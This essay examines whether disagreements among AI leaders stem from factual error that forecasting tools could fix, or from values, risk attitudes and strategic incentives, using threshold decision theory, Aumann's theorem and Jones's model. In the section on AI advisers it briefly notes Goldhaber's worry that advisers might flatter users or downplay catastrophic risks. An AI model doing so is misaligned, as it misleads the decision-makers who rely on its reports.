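# Are disputes over the AI transition factual enough for better forecasts to resolve?

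## The case for funding forecasting tools, and how to test its main assumption

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence comes to match and then exceed people at most important work. Elected politicians, senior officials and the heads of AI companies will make the large decisions of that period, and they disagree about how fast to build, what to regulate, and whether to strike agreements with rivals. One proposal is to give them better forecasts. A forecast, in the strict sense, is a stated probability for an event whose outcome people can later check, such as a 30% chance that a given law passes by the end of next year. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Researchers are trying to build AI systems that match or beat superforecasters at a small fraction of the cost.

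Funders of forecasting tools hope that a clearer view of what AI will do will help leaders make fewer mistakes, and that a shared view will help them agree. The second hope assumes that leaders disagree because some of them are wrong about the facts, in which case accurate forecasts should bring them together. But leaders may also want different things, accept different risks, or fear one another, and then accurate forecasts could leave their disagreements unchanged or even widen them.

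### The theory of change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a funder expects an activity to produce its benefit. For AI forecasting tools the chain runs roughly like this:

1. A funder pays for work on forecasting tools.
2. Good tools arrive sooner than they otherwise would.
3. Forecasts on the questions that leaders face become more accurate.
4. Leaders read the forecasts and trust them.
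5. Leaders revise their beliefs.
6. Their decisions improve, or become easier to reconcile with one another.

Much of the argument for this chain comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) places forecasting among "epistemic" applications, tools that help people work out what is true and what is likely to happen. Forecasts of new technologies and their strategic consequences would give people time to prepare. And if people trusted them enough, AI forecasters with strong track records "could help to align expectations between parties".

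Forethought accepts that companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, so a donor can usually hope to bring a tool forward only by months, or in some cases weeks. But it argues that a few months may matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly, because a protective tool could then arrive before the danger it addresses instead of after it. Donors can pay for specialised training data, benchmarks, interfaces, and "scaffolding", the software around a general-purpose model that fits it to a particular task. They can also act without the consensus that delaying a dangerous technology often requires.

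Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes the tools fairly concretely. The main one is "ambient superforecasting", which would let a user type a question about the future as if into a search engine and get back an estimate as good as a superforecaster's. One sample question is how good British AI will be in two years. Nobody could score an answer to that, so the system would first turn it into several precise questions, perhaps with the user's help choosing among them. For each, it would look up how often comparable things have happened, search for whatever is special about the present case, and produce a probability. It would then explain the results in plain terms, including where the precise questions differ from what the user had in mind. A companion tool would simulate a scenario hundreds of times so that a user could compare courses of action. Another would collect public information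 about a company or government and set out the likely motives behind an announcement.

Accuracy is probably the best-supported step in the argument. Forecasting questions resolve, so developers can score their systems and train them on the results. By February 2026, Forethought rated existing systems as comparable to strong human performers. A serious weakness is that forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and Forethought concedes that base rates help least on some of the most important questions. Current systems also often fail to detect when a question lies outside their competence. A good record on elections and inflation is therefore only indirect evidence that a system can judge the risk from an unprecedented technology.

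Forecasts must be useful as well as accurate. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a philanthropic funder's call for projects on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, makes relevance a criterion alongside accuracy. Most people have no reason to act differently when a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some action or event happens first, is often more helpful. Coefficient Giving's example is the level of emissions to expect if a government introduces a carbon tax of a certain size. The equivalent for AI would be the chance of a disaster if companies pause for two years, compared with the chance if they do not.

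Then somebody has to read the forecast and believe it. Forethought expects the first users to be governments, companies and other organisations, where even a useful tool can fail because someone must stake their reputation on introducing it. Coefficient Giving says a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers, so it invited proposals for tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly, and the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones. Forecasting has an advantage here because outsiders can easily see its successes and failures. Still, if Forethought is right about this trend, the early steps of the chain are getting easier, and the uncertainty is increasingly about what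 leaders do with the forecast.

The final step combines two claims, that better forecasts help decision-makers avoid mistakes and that they make different people's decisions more compatible. Coefficient Giving mostly argues the first. It expects decisions about AI to be made under time pressure and in unprecedented conditions, and thinks lawmakers, officials and executives are likely to make significant mistakes. This argument doesn't assume that forecasts produce agreement, because a leader who avoids a blunder benefits from the forecast even if every rival ignores it. Forethought makes that argument too, but also hopes that if many people have access to similar analyses, it will be harder for anyone to exploit a gap in what others know. However, Forethought also worries that if accuracy keeps rising with the amount of computing power used, the richest actors could buy the best foresight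 and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Their decisions would then serve their own goals better without being any more compatible with other people's.

Forethought does not claim that forecasts would be enough. In *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), the introduction to the series, Forethought hopes for fewer mistakes, more trust and less conflict, but says "very deep value disagreements" might remain. Its 2025 paper also treats conflicts of incentive as a problem for other tools, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification systems. The assumption to test is therefore that factual error accounts for enough of the disagreement among leaders that removing the error would noticeably reduce the disagreement.

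### The money behind the idea

Coefficient Giving planned to award about $8–10 million through its call, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. It was most interested in decisions that bear on global catastrophic risks, particularly from AI and biotechnology, though it expected most projects to be useful more widely. It also considered whether the funding might speed up AI development in general, for instance by producing useful training data, and judged that the net effect was more likely good than bad because of the modest scale of the funding and the nature of the work.

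Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications to the programme on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, and that it would finish evaluating the proposals but expected to support fewer projects than it had originally announced. The fund closed on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, and EA Funds, another grantmaker, lists forecasting among the supporting fields that its new Transformative AI Fund will back. The closure is therefore weak evidence for or against the theory of change. There is a livelier argument over whether forecasting has improved any decisions at all. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster contends that nearly $100 million has bought no tangible gains. The head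 of the Forecasting Research Institute disagrees.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two leaders who disagree about what to do may do so for at least four reasons.

They may disagree about facts by assigning different probabilities to the same events. One might think a new AI system has a one in five chance of causing a disaster, while the other thinks one in fifty.

Two people who agree on a forecast may still disagree about AI development because they hold different values. Suppose both expect faster development to bring medical advances ten years earlier, at some added risk to everyone who will ever live. One cares most about people who are ill today, and the other cares most about future generations.

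They may have different attitudes to risk, that is, to how much chance of loss they will accept for a given chance of gain. Two investors can value each sum of money alike, yet one will put everything into a single venture while the other refuses.

Finally, they may face strategic incentives, which are reasons to act based on what they expect their rivals to do. Two companies might both prefer that everyone move slowly, but both go fast because each expects the other to. Forethought describes a version of this with treaties, where every party would be happy with an agreement if it could trust the others to follow it, but without that trust they don't reach one. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

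Philosophers have long separated facts from everything else on this list. The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson drew the line sharply in a 1940s essay that opens the collection *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963). Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something more than the other does and neither is content to leave it at that, as when two friends want to have dinner together but one wants to go to a restaurant that the other dislikes.

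Most serious disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union wants higher wages and a company refuses. The two sides may disagree in belief about the cost of living, or about how much the company could pay and still make a profit. But their disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will agree but call this irrelevant, because it gives nobody a reason to change position. The argument ends if the company agrees to pay, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living, but it continues if they agree about every fact and still want different wages.

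Stevenson thought facts could still help settle such disputes, because attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child, for example, stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. But scientific methods can settle a dispute about what to do only to the extent that shared beliefs produce shared attitudes. Stevenson thought it was a good working rule to assume that they will, because the assumption keeps people looking for factual errors. He considered it "wholly without any proper foundation of probability" as a prediction, however. The hope that better forecasts will bring leaders together applies the same assumption to AI, so it also needs evidence.

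Desires can also influence beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of drinkers who want one more beer late at night and talk themselves into a convenient belief about when the pub closes. An executive who badly wants to release a product might similarly arrive at a low estimate of its dangers. The disagreement would then look factual, since the executive and the critic would quote different probabilities, but a better forecast would address the executive's estimate and not the desire behind it.

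Stevenson's "attitude" covers any way of being for or against something, so it includes values, risk attitudes and the union's interest in being paid more. Strategic incentives fit his scheme less neatly, because they rest partly on beliefs about what rivals will do, and those beliefs may be accurate. If two companies each correctly expect the other to race, a forecaster has no factual error to correct.

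### A threshold test

Some simple decision theory makes it possible to say when a shared forecast will end a dispute and when it will not. Suppose that a leader must choose between proceeding with a powerful new AI system and waiting. Proceeding brings a gain *B* if all goes well. If it goes badly it brings a loss *L*, which in the most serious case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The probability that it goes badly is *p*, and waiting brings 0. Both *B* and *L* are positive numbers on the leader's own scale of better and worse. The expected value of proceeding is then

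(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

and the leader should proceed only if this is greater than 0. Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *B* > *p* × (*B* + *L*), and so

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the leader's threshold probability, the probability of catastrophe above which they would rather wait than proceed. A leader who considers the loss nine times as large as the gain has a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if they consider the loss 99 times as large, and rises to 20% if they consider it four times as large.

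Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) calculated how likely a disease must be before a physician should treat it without further tests. Their threshold is 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is to a patient who has the disease and the harm is to one who does not. In the analogy to AI, waiting is the treatment and catastrophe is the disease. Waiting prevents a loss of *L* if catastrophe was coming and causes a loss of *B* if it was not, so the threshold is 1/(1 + *L*/*B*), or *B*/(*B* + *L*).

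Patients' values also affect the threshold for treatment. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) objected that the original model did not explicitly account for the decision maker's preferences. They added a weight for how bad a patient considers the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. In their formula, doubling that weight doubles the threshold. Two patients with the same scan and the same trial results can therefore make opposite choices about a blood-thinning drug without either misreading the evidence, because one dreads a bleed and the other a clot. They also acknowledge that doctors' real thresholds often differ from what the model prescribes, and one possible reason is that people often do not maximise expected utility. The formula describes how a consistent person would decide, and real leaders, too, will follow it only loosely.

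Suppose two leaders, Alma and Carl, both fully trust a forecasting system that puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%. What happens next depends on their starting positions.

| | Alma's estimate and threshold | Carl's estimate and threshold | Before the forecast | After both accept 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 20%, threshold 10% | 2%, threshold 10% | Alma waits, Carl proceeds | Both proceed |
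| Case 2 | 5%, threshold 1% | 5%, threshold 20% | Alma waits, Carl proceeds | Alma waits, Carl proceeds |
| Case 3 | 20%, threshold 10% | 2%, threshold 1% | Both wait | Alma proceeds, Carl waits |

In the first case, the forecast settles the dispute, as its funders hope. Alma and Carl weigh gain and loss identically, with *L* equal to nine times *B*, and differ only in their probability estimates. If *B* is 1, Alma values proceeding at 0.80 − 1.80 = −1.00 and Carl values it at 0.98 − 0.18 = +0.80. If both accept the forecast of 5%, each values proceeding at 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.50, and they no longer disagree. This is a factual dispute, meaning a disagreement about what to do that would end if the parties shared the same probabilities. Here it ends in favour of proceeding, so someone who funds forecasting in the hope of slowing AI down has no guarantee of that result.

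In the second case, the forecast matches what Alma and Carl already believed. For Alma the loss is 99 times the gain, so proceeding is worth 0.95 − 4.95 = −4.00. For Carl the loss is four times the gain, so proceeding is worth 0.95 − 0.20 = +0.75. If their thresholds differ because they value the outcomes differently, this is a value dispute, and it remains even when they agree on the probabilities. An observer couldn't distinguish this from a difference in risk attitude, because the threshold reflects both. Making the 5% figure more accurate won't help them. They might get further by discussing how much worse a catastrophe is than a delay.

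In the third case, better information ends an agreement. Alma thinks catastrophe is quite likely and would accept a 10% risk. Carl thinks it unlikely but would accept hardly any risk. With *B* at 1 again, each values proceeding at −1.00, so both would sign the same petition for a pause. The forecast then lowers Alma's estimate of the risk and raises Carl's. Proceeding is now worth +0.50 to Alma and −4.00 to Carl, so they no longer agree on a pause.

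Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term "spurious unanimity" for agreements of this sort, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants the bridge. Some expect it to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will end, and they want it to end. Others value the old way of life and expect only light traffic and a little more convenience. A credible forecast of heavy traffic would turn the second group against the bridge.

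The citizens' agreement, like Alma and Carl's, depends on differences of belief and attitude that happen to cancel out. The two cases are not identical, because the citizens want opposite things, whereas Alma and Carl both dread a catastrophe and differ only in how much. Mongin also shows that such agreements need not be rare. In the standard theory of rational choice, if two people hold different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they will agree for opposite reasons. He concludes that such an agreement carries no moral weight and gives an outside observer no reason to endorse it. By that standard, Alma and Carl lost nothing of value when the forecast ended their agreement, though a campaigner who had spent years building a coalition for a pause would probably disagree.

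The three cases follow from one rule: two people who accept the same forecast still disagree only if it falls between their thresholds. With thresholds of 1% and 10%, a forecast of 5% leaves them opposed, but at 0.5% both would proceed and at 30% both would wait. People with different values can therefore still have a factual dispute. If Alma's threshold were 8% and Carl's 12%, the 5% forecast would settle their argument as completely as in the first case. The funders' hope depends on how wide the gap between thresholds is and whether good forecasters' probabilities tend to fall inside it.

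The rule makes the strong assumption that both leaders fully adopt the forecast. In the first case, Alma's estimate has to fall from 20% to below 10% before she changes her mind, which is two-thirds of the way to 5%. If she moves only halfway, to 12.5%, she still waits and the dispute continues. So leaders who only partly trust a forecast may act no differently, even when their disagreement is entirely factual.

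Alma and Carl also cannot get the same benefit by averaging their own opinions. The average of 20% and 2% is 11%, which is above their common threshold, so they would agree to wait, whereas the forecast would have led them to agree to proceed. Averaging can also waste information that only one party has. In an example from Mongin, one ball in ten in an urn is white, and two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Each must then give the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. A person who has drawn a white ball reasons that the other probably drew a black one, which would make the total one, and so answers 10%. If both answer 10%, the average is also 10%. But anyone who hears both answers can infer that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. A forecaster who learns what each leader knows may therefore reach a probability that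 no average of their opinions would produce.

Thresholds, too, depend partly on facts, because the size of *B* depends on questions such as how many diseases advanced AI would cure and how soon. Carl might have a high threshold only because he expects enormous medical benefits, and a forecast of half those benefits would lower it without changing his values. Setting the value of waiting at 0 is also a simplification, since a leader who expects a rival to go ahead regardless may see waiting as a loss, which raises the threshold. A fair test would give people the same forecasts of the benefits, the dangers and rivals' behaviour, and then measure how much they still disagreed.

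To apply the test to real leaders, a researcher needs to know how likely each of them thinks a catastrophe is, and also their threshold, meaning how likely it would have to be before they changed course. The estimates alone are not enough, because Alma and Carl start from 20% and 2% both when the forecast leads them to agree and when it leaves them divided. Only Carl's threshold differs between the two cases. Public debate contains many estimates but very few thresholds. Without knowing the thresholds, a researcher could still check whether people whose estimates already match favour the same policies, or track what people support after their estimates change.

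## The view that most disagreement is factual

Economists argued for shared predictions long before anyone proposed AI forecasters. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) argued that disputes over economic policy in the West come mostly from different predictions about what a policy will do, much more than from different basic values. In his example, supporters and opponents of a minimum wage both want the poor to earn a living wage, but supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty, and opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. Friedman thought that agreement on the consequences would do much to produce agreement on the law. He added that his view was itself a factual claim that evidence could refute. He also restricted it to "disinterested citizens", which excludes the heads of AI companies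 and governments.

Scott Alexander's *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) contrasts two views of politics, building on a distinction he credited to a commenter. Mistake theorists see politics as something like medicine, with doctors arguing over the best treatment for a patient they all want to cure. Conflict theorists see it as a war between groups with opposed interests, in which power matters much more than debate. A mistake theorist need not think opponents are stupid. Alexander distinguishes easy mistakes, which only foolish people make, from hard ones, where the evidence is complicated and incomplete. Mistakes about the risks of advanced AI are clearly of the hard kind.

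### Shulman's case for AI advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed scenarios of advanced AI, applied the mistake view to the AI transition in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He argues that many heated questions have factual answers that are difficult or expensive to find, so people with different biases reach different conclusions. If the evidence gives a claim a 70% probability of being true, people who like the claim may treat it as certain, while those who dislike it may treat it as false. AI could make the unbiased estimate cheap enough for everyone to have.

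Shulman doesn't expect rivals to trust each other's AI systems. Left and right, or two governments, could each train a model to predict events accurately and examine its internal workings to find out which claims it represents as true. He expects models built this way to give the same answers, much as scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived. Even people who couldn't follow the reasoning would notice that opponents' systems gave the same answers.

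He thinks leaders would listen because they want results and may lose power without them. They could use systems that their allies had built or audited, and they wouldn't have to convince the public before changing their decisions. He also thinks that apparent disputes about values often contain factual errors. For example, people who wanted to keep women out of certain professions made false predictions about what would happen if women entered them. His best guess is that AI will eventually bring "largely convergence on empirical truth wherever it exists". 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* calls convergence on values more speculative than better forecasting.

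Shulman's main example is COVID-19. The pandemic cost more than $10 trillion, and a 1% yearly chance of a loss that large would justify spending up to $100 billion a year to prevent it. Good advisers would have made this clear beforehand. When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have played down the danger to protect their careers. An adviser would have told them to report it, and following the advice would have protected them from blame. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. An adviser could have shown the president how the delay threatened his re-election.

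President Trump also wanted a vaccine quickly. An adviser would have recommended challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works. It would also have identified the rules and officials likely to delay those trials. Shulman thinks it was worth spending at least ten times as much on early vaccine production. Politicians held back partly because they feared embarrassment if they bought a vaccine that failed. If everyone could have seen that the best estimate favoured buying, refusing would have been more embarrassing than buying.

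The advisers in this story never change anyone's goals, but only some of them correct a leader's mistake. The Wuhan officials and the politicians who feared blame may have understood the danger already. They would have acted differently because their superiors or voters could see the same forecast. Much of the benefit therefore depends on forecasts being public rather than delivered in private briefings. The pandemic is also a favourable example, because almost every government wanted it to end and Shulman could choose the remedies with hindsight.

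His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as understanding. An opposition party might ask its own advisers how to delay the vaccine so that the president would lose the election. Shulman replied that many activists and voters would find this horrible, and that such tactics succeed largely because voters blame the wrong people. Under President Obama, for instance, critics accused Republicans in Congress of creating gridlock and then campaigning against it. Voters with good advisers could ask which party would leave them better off in four years, and could tell the damage a hurricane did from the damage caused by a poor response to it. Shulman thinks the political effect would be enormous if even 5% of voters switched sides because of the answers.

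This is a good reply for elections, because voters can punish sabotage and have a reason to. But no electorate can vote out both the American and the Chinese governments, and AI companies answer to investors and customers who may gain from a race. Shulman also admits that trust is hardest to establish when one country or company is far ahead in AI. The one behind can't properly check the leader's advice, and the leader may refuse to hand over its model because its bargaining power comes from the model. An agreement could also be especially valuable in that situation.

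### Aumann's agreement theorem

One reason to expect honest people to converge is mathematical. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities someone would hold before receiving any private evidence. An estimate is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In practice, two people can make their estimates common knowledge by telling each other what they are and trusting each other.

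Suppose two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw without being told, and both move to 1/2.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that Alma puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and Carl puts it at 2%, that they share a prior, and that both estimates are common knowledge. In every situation consistent with their common knowledge, Alma's estimate is 20%, though her evidence may differ. The probability of catastrophe averaged over all these situations must therefore be 20%. The same reasoning about Carl gives 2%. A single prior cannot give two different averages over the same situations, so Alma and Carl cannot have met all the conditions.

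Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as in one of Aumann's examples, put here in terms of cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Alma and Carl must estimate the probability that it is either 1 or 4. Alma learns only whether the card is in the lower or upper pair, and Carl learns only whether it is card 4. The card is 1. Alma says 1/2, since it could be 1 or 2, and Carl says 1/3, since it could be 1, 2 or 3. Each can work out the other's estimate before hearing it.

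The difference disappears once they speak. Carl's answer makes it common knowledge that the card is not 4. If the card were 3, Alma would now know it and drop to 0. When she repeats 1/2, Carl can rule out 3 and move to 1/2 too.

Real subjects are far more complicated than cards, but complexity is a smaller obstacle than it seems. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes a 2005 result by Scott Aaronson for people who take turns stating their estimates. To bring the estimates within a distance ε of each other, with probability 1 − δ, they need a number of messages that grows at most in proportion to

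1 / (ε² × δ)

however complicated their evidence is. For a 90% chance of coming within ten percentage points, ε and δ are both 0.1, and the formula gives 1,000. Two leaders and their staffs could manage that if they met the theorem's other conditions.

The assumption of a common prior is probably the least realistic. Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, though he thought suspicions of bias might explain this. Nobody has lived through an AI transition, so estimates of its dangers depend heavily on what people compare it with. One leader may start from the record of earlier technologies, most of which turned out well, and another from what happened to other species when humans arrived. If these starting points are innate rather than based on different evidence, exchanging estimates gives neither leader a reason to revise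 their own.

Leaders also have reasons to distrust what they hear. A chief executive who is raising money or lobbying against a law may understate a danger, and a government may hide what its scientists have found. *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* points out that even two honest people will fail to converge if one wrongly believes the other is lying.

Each government would also need to know how the other reasons. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, constructed examples in which people share a prior, update on true evidence, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates, but still disagree. In some of these examples, they disagree because it is not common knowledge that they share a prior. Two governments could therefore reason identically and still disagree because neither was sure that the other reasoned the same way. Even if they converged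 on a probability, the threshold test would still apply, since they might disagree about how much risk to accept.

AI advisers might supply some of what is missing. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber proposes advisers with "shared epistemics", common foundations that let people trust the reasoning of one another's systems. Each leader could then predict what the other leaders' advisers were telling them, which would come close to common knowledge. Goldhaber acknowledges that the advisers might flatter their users, that AI companies have an incentive to make them play down catastrophic risks, and that many groups will falsely advertise their systems as truthful.

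### Do people want the truth?

Aumann's theorem makes everyday disagreement rather puzzling. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson reviewed later work and found that the result holds even when people have internal biases, limited computing power or slight doubts about each other's honesty. Small doubts should leave only small differences of opinion. But the result does depend on people having common priors, and without them people can easily disagree.

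Cowen and Hanson describe a simple sign that people are not learning from each other as they should. John says a passing car was six years old, and Mary, after hearing him, says it was three. If both are reasoning well, Mary cannot predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below three, because her estimate already takes his opinion into account and his next one will take hers into account. In real conversations, she can usually predict that his next estimate will still be above three.

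Cowen and Hanson think the best explanation for disagreement is that people begin with an unearned belief that their judgement is better than other people's. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this habit in others but don't notice it in themselves. Academics who accept the theorem go on disagreeing, even with one another, so ignorance of it isn't the problem. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people are not simply seeking the truth. Beliefs also serve other purposes. A salesman sells more if he believes in his product, and a scientist who overrates a project may work harder on it.

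This partly supports the view that most disagreement is factual. A dispute can last for years and feel like a clash of principles even when it is about probabilities and at least one side is making an error. A forecaster with a public record could also help two confident people work out whose judgement is better, which they can't settle between themselves.

But other people's opinions are already an easy source of evidence to get, and people routinely give them too little weight. They could also give too little weight to an AI forecast, especially if it contradicts a belief they have a stake in, as it might for the executive who badly wants to release a product. Shulman answers that leaders who ignore reality get bad results and lose power. This is more convincing for vaccines, where the results arrive within months, than for an existential catastrophe, where the first clear result could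 come too late for anyone to correct the mistake.

### Drexler's argument from abundance

Leaders with accurate beliefs might still fight over who gets what. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that they would have much less reason to fight if they understood how much AI could produce. A change is "Pareto-preferred" if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would strongly prefer it to the present.

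Drexler's article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) compares a world in which total resources grow by half with one in which they grow a thousandfold. It measures benefit on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling counts equally. Going from $100,000 to $200,000, for example, is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose two parties start with equal shares, and each can either settle for half of the new total or try to take 90% of it. The benefits, in natural logarithms, are as follows.

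| | Resources grow by half | Resources grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Each party takes half | +0.41 | +6.91 |
| One party takes 90% | +0.99 | +7.50 |
| The other is left with 10% | −1.20 | +5.30 |

A party that starts with half the resources and ends with 10% is worse off if the total grows by 50%, but 200 times richer if it grows a thousandfold. On a logarithmic scale, taking 90% instead of half adds 0.59 in both cases, so the scale alone doesn't make greed less rewarding. Drexler notes this, and relies on the observation that most people would be keener to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall.

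The stronger part of the argument concerns risk. Suppose that an attempt to take 90% has a probability *r* of starting a conflict that leaves both parties where they began, at 0. If resources grow by half, the attempt is worthwhile only if (1 − *r*) × 0.99 is greater than 0.41, so *r* must be below about 59%. If they grow a thousandfold, (1 − *r*) × 7.50 must be greater than 6.91, so *r* must be below about 8%. Both thresholds would be lower if the conflict also destroyed what the parties already had. In a 2018 talk of the same name, Drexler said that in a future of great abundance, fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd.

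This argument is factual because the parties' goals stay the same. They become more willing to share when they learn how large the gains could be, and Drexler stresses that they must understand this in advance. A leader who expects AI to add only a few percent to economic growth has little reason to change strategy.

The argument works less well for things that people cannot all have more of, such as status and military superiority. If a leader cares only about the country's share of world power, a thousandfold expansion doesn't change how much better 90% is than 50%, so it doesn't lower the risk of conflict the leader would accept. Drexler accepts that the desire for status limits his argument, although he thinks great inequality would matter less if everyone lived well. He also says the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

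Military primacy is a harder case, because governments often want it more for safety than for prestige. A country that becomes a thousand times richer may still feel less secure if its rival becomes two thousand times richer and can disarm it. Drexler answers that truly defensive systems could protect the weaker side even when resources are very unequal. He doesn't demonstrate this, though much of his argument depends on it. Whether such defences are possible is largely a factual question, so good forecasts might help to answer it. But if they are impossible, accurate forecasts of abundance would not remove rivals' well-founded fear of coming second.

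### What the factual view predicts

If most disagreement is factual, people who give similar probabilities for the effects of AI should mostly support the same policies, even if they belong to different parties or work for rival companies. People who change their estimates should also change which policies they support, without first changing their values or receiving new assurances from rivals. If values or attitudes to risk matter more, people with matching estimates will often still disagree about policy. If strategic incentives matter more, leaders may agree about the danger and race anyway, though some who hold the factual view believe that racing states are misreading their own interests.

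If most disagreement is factual, estimates would also move closer together when people exchange evidence in good faith. Forecasters have tested this by experiment. Models that opposing factions train for accuracy would give similar answers, and leaders would sometimes act on those answers even when they were unwelcome.

Drexler's argument implies that, among leaders who expect AI to be safe enough to use, those who foresee the largest gains should be the most willing to share them. But a leader who mainly wants primacy would respond to the same forecast by trying harder to reach those gains first.

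## The view that values and attitudes to risk divide the parties

People who stress values and attitudes to risk can still think forecasts are useful. But they think leaders' threshold probabilities are so far apart that a realistic forecast will often fall between them. Two recent models of AI policy help show how wide the gap can be, because they leave out rivals and, in both, people with identical estimates of the risk can reach different decisions.

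### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. (A journal version followed in 2024, and the figures here come from the working paper.) In his simpler model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year for as long as it runs, and each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. Society has to decide when to switch the AI off, and the best moment comes when

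value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly risk

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. For an average American that multiple is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000. Growth of 10% divided by a risk of 1% is 10. So society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

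How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. γ also describes a person's attitude to gambling with income. If a coin toss would double your income for life on heads, you would risk losing up to half of it on tails with a γ of 1, up to a third with a γ of 2, and up to about a quarter with a γ of 3.

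These attitudes don't sound very different, but they lead to very different AI policies. With a γ of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, which makes people 57% richer and carries a 4% chance of extinction. With a γ of 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

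However, if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the disagreement disappears. Growth divided by risk is then only 5, which is less than 6, so nobody should switch the AI on. A forecaster could therefore settle the argument by establishing that the risk was 2%, but people would still be decades apart if it turned out to be 1%.

Jones's other model is closer to the choice in the threshold test, because society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. For a γ of 2, he measures the welfare of one person in one year as

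7 − 1/*c*

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average, and being dead counts as 0. Today's consumption therefore gives a welfare of 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. Jones then adds up welfare over all future years, giving later years less weight. Ordinary growth of 2% a year produces a total of 325, and AI-driven growth of 10% produces 341.7. Society should adopt the AI if

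(1 − *p*) × 341.7 > 325

which means that *p*, the probability of extinction, must be below 4.9%. In the terms of the threshold test, the gain *B* is 16.7 and the loss *L* is 325.

The highest acceptable risk for other assumptions is as follows. (For the first column Jones uses a γ of 1.01.)

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ about 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
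| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and lives twice as long | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If AI brings only growth, any forecast between 1.9% and 35% leaves some of these people opposed to each other. The 5% forecast that Alma and Carl accepted falls well inside that range.

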